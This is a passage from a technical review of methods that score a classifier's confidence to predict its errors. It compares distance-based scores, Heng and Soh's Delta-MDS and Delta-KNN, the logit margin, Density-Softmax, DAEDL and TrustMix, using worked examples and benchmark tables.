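One of their results looks like a mistake. Swapping the OOD score and the confidence score shouldn't change which inputs the system can accept, because an input has to pass both thresholds either way. But on CIFAR-100 with near-OOD data, DS-AURC was 0.198 with ViM as the OOD score and MSP as the confidence score, and 0.673 with the roles swapped. They take this difference as evidence that ViM is a poor confidence score. Xia and Bouganis's error AUROCs are better evidence for that conclusion.

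Better training and a second score each helped, and combining them helped further on far data but not on near data. Li, Sha and colleagues' training method, SURE+, blends training images with one another and with textures, optimizes for flat minima and averages the network's weights over time. On CIFAR-100 with far data, SURE+ lowered DS-AURC from 0.368 to 0.314 with MSP alone, while adding KNN to the ordinary network lowered it to 0.335. SURE+ and KNN together lowered it to 0.253. On near data, SURE+ lowered DS-AURC from 0.202 to 0.173, and adding KNN brought no further gain.

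## Can distance scores be redesigned or combined to predict errors?

A distance score predicts errors much better when it compares an input with examples the classifier got wrong as well as examples it got right. For EVA, a large image classifier, this change made the Mahalanobis score about as good as the logit margin, and adding the two gave a slightly better ranking than the margin alone. Most of the combined score's gain over MSP came from the margin, which doesn't use distances.

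### The Trust Score

An ordinary distance score measures how far an input is from the nearest class. A classifier's mistakes depend more on whether a second class is almost as close. The Trust Score, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares the two distances. As a measure of suspicion, it is

s(x) = (distance to the predicted class) / (distance to the nearest other class)

where each distance runs to nearby training examples of that class. Suppose one input is 2 away from its predicted class and 2.2 away from another class, while a second input is 10 and 30 away. Their scores are 0.91 and 0.33. The first input is more suspect, although the second is five times as far from its predicted class.

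This is closer to Chow's rule than a plain distance is. In the earlier example of two classes on a line, with distances measured to the class means, the ambiguous input at x = 0 scores 1 and the remote input at x = 5 scores 0.43.

Heng and Soh note that the Trust Score was ineffective on high-dimensional images. A likely reason is that irrelevant dimensions make all distances nearly equal. Suppose two class means are 6 apart in one feature, and 3,000 other features contain only noise with variance 1. The typical distance is then 77.5 between two members of the same class and 77.7 between members of different classes. The ratio is 0.997, so even an example that clearly belongs to one class looks ambiguous.

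### Correct predictions against wrong ones

Heng and Soh start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about choosing between two explanations of an observation. Among all rules that wrongly reject the first explanation equally often, the one that least often wrongly accepts it compares the observation's density under the two explanations. Here the explanations are that the prediction is correct and that it is wrong, so the best confidence score is

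p_correct(x) / p_wrong(x)

The numerator is the density of inputs that the classifier gets right, and the denominator is the density of those it gets wrong. If a is the classifier's overall accuracy and r(x) the error probability, Bayes' rule gives

(1 − r(x)) / r(x) = (a / (1 − a)) · p_correct(x) / p_wrong(x)

If a classifier is 80% accurate, an input that is twice as common among correct predictions as among wrong ones has 8 to 1 odds of being classified correctly, or an error probability of 11%. The error probability falls as the ratio of the two frequencies rises, so the lemma ranks inputs exactly as Chow's rule does. Heng and Soh's new step is to estimate the ranking from the location of past mistakes in feature space instead of from the softmax probabilities.

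Their first score, Δ-MDS, adapts the Mahalanobis score. It sorts the training examples into those that the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, then computes class means and a shared covariance for each group. With D_correct(h) and D_wrong(h) as the Mahalanobis scores from the two groups, the new score is

s(x) = D_correct(h) − D_wrong(h)

The second score, Δ-KNN, does the same with nearest neighbours. If uᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest correctly classified training example and vᵢ the distance to the i-th nearest misclassified one,

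s(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ log uᵢ − (1/k) Σᵢ log vᵢ

(Heng and Soh define both as confidence scores, with the opposite sign.)

The two classes on a line show what the subtraction does. The classifier's mistakes there are all inputs that fall on the wrong side of 0, and most lie close to it. In each class, the correctly classified inputs have a mean 2.06 away from 0 and a variance of 0.89, while the misclassified ones have a mean only 0.37 away from 0 and a variance of 0.11. These values give the following scores:

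| x | Error probability | Mahalanobis | D_correct | D_wrong | Δ-MDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.77 | 1.22 | 3.55 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.0 | 23.2 | −23.2 |
| 5 | 0.000000002 | 9 | 9.8 | 187.3 | −177.5 |

The plain Mahalanobis score rejects x = 5 first. Δ-MDS puts all three inputs in the same order as Chow's rule, because x = 5 is far from the correct predictions but much further from the mistakes. For the same reason, Δ-MDS does not flag an input just for being unusual. It would rank an input at x = 100 as extremely safe, which is right only if the pattern near the boundary continues that far.

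### The logit margin as a baseline

The logit margin also compares the two leading classes, but it uses the classifier's own output. It has long been used as a confidence score for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Liang and colleagues applied margin scores to deep classifiers because softmax scores depend on the scale of the logits. In the earlier temperature scaling example, halving the logits reversed the order of two images by MSP. Their logit margins fell from 1 and 2.5 to 0.5 and 1.25, so their order by margin stayed the same. The margin also needs no training data, which matters for large pretrained models whose training data are private.

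The margin is not always the better score in theory. Heng and Soh show that MSP ranks inputs optimally if the top softmax probability is the true probability of being correct. The margin does so only under the further condition that nearly all the remaining probability belongs to the second class. The exact relation is

exp(margin) = (p₁ / (1 − p₁)) · (1 + L / p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest probabilities and L is the total for all other classes. With two classes, L is 0 and the margin ranks inputs as MSP does. With more classes, the margin favours an input whose remaining probability is spread over many classes, even if its chance of error is the same. Its practical advantage comes from avoiding badly scaled or rounded softmax values.

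### How much does distance add to the margin?

Heng and Soh tested their scores on EVA, on a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, and on CLIP as a "zero-shot" classifier, which matches images with class names without training on ImageNet's labels. The shifted datasets include sketches, severely corrupted images and a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, each combined with the ordinary ImageNet test images.

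The text experiment used DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on Amazon product reviews. The table gives AURC multiplied by 100. The EVA and ResNet-50 columns average the results on ImageNet and three shifted versions of it. The CLIP column covers three more shifted datasets, and the last column is for reviews under covariate shift.

| Score | EVA | CLIP | ResNet-50 | Amazon Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
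| MSP | 5.43 | 8.43 | 16.5 | 13.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 5.60 | 11.3 | 39.9 | 22.2 |
| KNN | 5.56 | 9.83 | 36.4 | 21.3 |
| Logit margin | 4.11 | 5.67 | 16.2 | 14.1 |
| Δ-MDS | 4.18 | 6.50 | 21.1 | 14.4 |
| Δ-KNN | 4.31 | 5.89 | 25.3 | 14.2 |
| Δ-MDS and margin | 3.86 | 5.12 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| Δ-KNN and margin | 4.00 | 5.01 | 16.0 | 13.8 |

The redesign improved both distance scores on every model. It helped most where the plain scores had failed. On Amazon Reviews, for example, the Mahalanobis score trailed MSP, and Δ-MDS closed most of that gap. But neither new score beat the logit margin on average on any of the three image models, and both did clearly worse than MSP on the ResNet-50.

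The combined scores beat the margin alone. On EVA, replacing MSP with the margin lowered AURC by 1.32, and adding Δ-MDS lowered it by another 0.25, a 6% reduction from the margin's AURC. Adding Δ-KNN lowered AURC by 12% on CLIP, and adding Δ-MDS lowered it by about 2% on the ResNet-50. On the ResNet-50's test set with sketches, however, MSP alone (23.4) did better than the best combination (24.1).

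Distance and margin partly correct the same weakness in MSP. On CLIP, adding Δ-KNN to MSP lowered AURC from 8.43 to 5.62, about the same as the margin alone. Adding MSP to the margin gave 5.61, while adding Δ-KNN gave 5.01. Distance therefore improved the margin more than a second logit-based score did, but much less than it improved MSP.

MSP was an unusually weak baseline on CLIP. On ordinary ImageNet images, it had the same AURC as the largest logit, 9.08, compared with 4.83 for the margin. This suggests that CLIP's softmax probabilities were nearly equal across the thousand classes. MSP would then depend mostly on the size of the largest logit and very little on its lead over the second.

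The same caution applies to one result that seems to favour plain distance. With EVA on the sketch test set, the Mahalanobis score had an AURC of 7.26 and KNN had 7.15, both better than MSP's 8.15. In the FD-Shifts benchmark, the Mahalanobis score lost to MSP under every covariate shift. The reversal is probably due more to MSP's poor result than to any strength of distance, because the margin had an even better AURC of 5.90 on the same images with EVA. With the ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis score's normalised AURC on the same test set was 1.19, which is worse than rejecting images at random.

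On Amazon Reviews, MSP was slightly better than the margin, so Heng and Soh also combined MSP with Δ-MDS. This lowered AURC from 12.2 to 11.9 on familiar reviews and from 13.9 to 13.6 under covariate shift.

### Why did this combination help?

Heng and Soh combine scores by multiplying the margin by a weight λ and adding it to the distance-based confidence. They found that choosing λ to give the two parts similar magnitudes was enough. For Δ-MDS and the margin, λ was 1,000 on EVA and 10,000 on CLIP, because differences between Mahalanobis distances are far larger than differences between logits. Varying the weight for Δ-KNN changed the CLIP results little.

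Adding the two scores helps when they make different mistakes. Heng and Soh prove that the sum is optimal if the density of correct predictions is proportional to the product of the two densities implied by the scores, with one raised to the power λ, and the same holds for wrong predictions. This is a strong condition, and they present it as an explanation of the sum's structure rather than something that must hold in practice.

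Gogulapati's attempt to combine softmax scores with a distance made the ranking worse. That distance measured only how unusual an image was for its predicted class, while Heng and Soh's distances also use the locations of known errors. SIRC, which combines MSP with a feature score but doesn't use known errors, also did worse than MSP on all three image models in Heng and Soh's tests.

Two comparisons would help to explain the remaining gain. The first would add the plain Mahalanobis score to the margin, to test whether the redesign matters once the margin is included. The second would use a logit-based score tuned on the same labelled images, because Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN use labels to find the classifier's mistakes, while MSP and the margin do not. Cattelan and Silva's adjusted logits would be a natural choice, since they gave clear gains on most ImageNet classifiers.

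### Three assumptions

Δ-MDS assumes that the features of correct and wrong predictions are both Gaussian. Heng and Soh support this with Lee and colleagues' link between Gaussian classes and softmax. But the features of wrong predictions are unlikely to be Gaussian, since they often lie in a strip along a decision boundary. The results across models partly fit the softmax argument. Δ-MDS did better than Δ-KNN on EVA and the ResNet-50, which were both trained with ordinary softmax, and worse on CLIP, which was trained to match images with text.

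Δ-KNN makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the distance to a single neighbour is noisy when the set of examples is finite. Averaging the log distances to the 25 nearest neighbours improved AURC on CLIP only slightly, from 6.03 to 5.89.

A more basic requirement is that the network make enough mistakes on its training set. Guérin and colleagues' ResNet-34 made only 127 mistakes on its training images, too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for its 512 features. Those mistakes may also be on mislabelled or very unusual images, unlike the errors the network makes on new data. A developer could instead use mistakes on labelled images outside the training set, but would need a large number of such images.

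CLIP avoids part of this problem. Because it was not trained on ImageNet's labels, its mistakes on the ImageNet training images should resemble its mistakes on test images. This may be one reason the redesign helped so much with CLIP, where it reduced the Mahalanobis score's AURC from 11.3 to 5.0 on ordinary ImageNet images.

Heng and Soh also tested how many labelled images the combined scores need on CLIP:

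| Share of ImageNet training images | Δ-MDS and margin | Δ-KNN and margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | – | 4.81 |
| 1% | 10.5 | 4.58 |
| 10% | 4.19 | 4.17 |
| 50% | 4.14 | 3.98 |
| 100% | 4.13 | 3.98 |

The margin alone had an AURC of 4.83. With 1% of the images, or about 13 per class, adding Δ-MDS more than doubled the AURC, because that is too few images to estimate class means and covariances reliably. Δ-KNN degraded gradually with fewer images, but gave almost no improvement with about one image per class.

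The third assumption is that errors under shift resemble errors on the training data. In theory, p_correct and p_wrong describe all test inputs, including shifted ones, but Heng and Soh estimate both from ordinary training images. A sketch that the classifier gets wrong in a new way may therefore be far from the known mistakes.

The results suggest that Δ-MDS loses some, but not all, of its advantage over the Mahalanobis score when the test set also contains sketches or corrupted images. On EVA, replacing the Mahalanobis score with Δ-MDS reduced normalised AURC by 43% on ImageNet alone and by about 30% when either sketches or corrupted images were added. On CLIP, the reductions were 63% on ImageNet alone, 54% with sketches added and 47% with corrupted images added.

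The new scores also did well on images from new classes, even though the training set has no mistakes of that kind. Over four such datasets, average AURC on EVA was 8.20 for MSP, 6.80 for the margin, 6.60 for the plain Mahalanobis score and 5.70 for Δ-MDS. Adding the margin to Δ-MDS did not improve it further (5.75). The new scores may do well here because many images from new classes have features between those of the known classes, where ordinary mistakes also lie. The example on a line suggests that Δ-MDS would be less reliable for new classes far to one side of the known ones.

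### Letting density change the softmax probabilities

Another approach is to adjust the classifier's probabilities according to density before ranking inputs. Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, multiply all the logits by the density of the feature vector, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

p = softmax(q(h) · z)

A density close to 1 leaves the prediction almost unchanged, while a density close to 0 brings all logits close to 0 and makes the classes nearly equally likely. Bui and Liu estimate the density with a normalising flow, a network that transforms the features into a simple distribution whose density is known. They train the feature extractor with a gradient penalty, then retrain the final layer with the density included.

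Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, use a similar multiplication in a method called DAEDL. In evidential learning, a network predicts a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set of probabilities. DAEDL takes its density from DDU's Gaussians and rescales the log density:

w(x) = (log q(h) − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

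"Lowest" and "highest" are the minimum and maximum log densities in the training set, and the method clips w to the range [0, 1]. The expected class probabilities are then softmax(w(x) · z).

With two classes, both methods multiply the logit margin by a weight for familiarity. The effect on the ranking depends strongly on that weight, as the example on a line shows. The true logit margin is 4|x|, and the table assumes that the most unusual training input is at x = 5.7. The last three columns give the top class's probability without retraining the final layer:

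| x | Error probability | Unadjusted | Weighted by density | Weighted by rescaled log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.917 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 |
| 5 | 0.000000002 | 0.999999998 | 0.56 | 0.999 |

Weighting by the density makes x = 5 more suspect than x = 0.6, although an error is far less likely at x = 5. Weighting by the log density, which falls more slowly, keeps x = 0.6 more suspect. However, it gives every input beyond x = 5.7 a top probability of 0.5, and a single unusual training example can determine where that cutoff lies.

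Bui and Liu's main experiments measure accuracy, likelihood, calibration and OOD detection, but not how well the probabilities rank errors. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Density-Softmax had a calibration error of 6.0%, compared with 15.3% for an ordinary network and 8.7% for a deep ensemble, and it was almost as fast as the ordinary network. It was also more accurate than the ordinary network (79.2% against 76.1%). This gain in accuracy must come from the altered training, because multiplying all logits by the same positive number, as Density-Softmax does, never changes which is largest.

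Yoon and Kim tested error detection by measuring the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) for separating correct from wrong predictions on familiar CIFAR-10 images. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the classifier's accuracy. DAEDL scored 0.991, and the next-best method, another form of evidential learning, scored 0.987.

Part of that small lead comes from DAEDL's higher accuracy, 91.1% compared with 89.2% for the other method. DAEDL achieves 0.90 of the possible improvement over a random ranking, and the other method achieves 0.88. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary softmax network ranked by MSP or the logit margin, so it doesn't show whether DAEDL predicts errors better than these simple baselines.

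### TrustMix

Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, separate the question of when to trust a classifier from the question of what to predict when trust is low. Their method leaves the trained network unchanged. It computes a Mahalanobis distance D(x) to the training data as a whole, usually averaged over several layers, and turns it into a trust weight:

T(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(g(D(x))))

Here g is a small network whose output can't fall as the distance grows, so trust can't rise. As the distance increases without limit, T approaches 0. For each class, the method then mixes the network's logit z with a fallback value:

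m = T · z + (1 − T) · μ₀

v = T · ρ² + (1 − T) · σ₀² + T · (1 − T) · (z − μ₀)²

p = softmax(m / √(1 + (π²/8) · v))

μ₀ and σ₀² are the mean and variance of that class's logit over the training set, and ρ² is a learned variance for the network's own logits. (The full method also rescales the logits slightly.) Suppose an image has logits of 4 and 0, the trust weight is 0.2, ρ² is 0, and the fallback has mean 0 and variance 4 for both classes. The top probability then falls from 0.98 to 0.57.

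TrustMix learns g from ordinary validation images, with no OOD examples. It can do this because some of those images are more unusual than others, and the classifier tends to predict worse on the unusual ones. When Ziomek and colleagues removed the most distant images from the validation set, performance under shift usually dropped more than when they removed the same number at random.

On severely corrupted CIFAR-100 images, TrustMix reduced the calibration error of a Wide-ResNet from 28.8% to 19.2%, while temperature scaling reduced it to 22.5%. On corrupted ImageNet images, the calibration error of a ViT-B transformer was 2.1% with TrustMix, 2.8% without any adjustment and 10.1% with temperature scaling. The results for likelihood were less consistent. On a ResNet-152, TrustMix increased the average log loss on corrupted images from 3.49 to 3.67.

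Ziomek and colleagues didn't test how well the adjusted probabilities rank errors or how accurate a system would be after rejecting some inputs. TrustMix can change that ranking. It can give two images with the same logits different probabilities, because their trust weights can differ. It can also change the predicted class, because the variance differs between logits.

The closest evidence is the rank correlation between distance and log loss, which was 0.40 on CIFAR-10, 0.32 on CIFAR-100 and 0.39 on ImageNet, so predictions tended to be worse for images further from the training data. But the tests mixed ordinary and corrupted images, and some of the correlation may come from distance separating the two groups. The correlation also doesn't show that distance adds anything to the logit margin, which already uses information from the same features.
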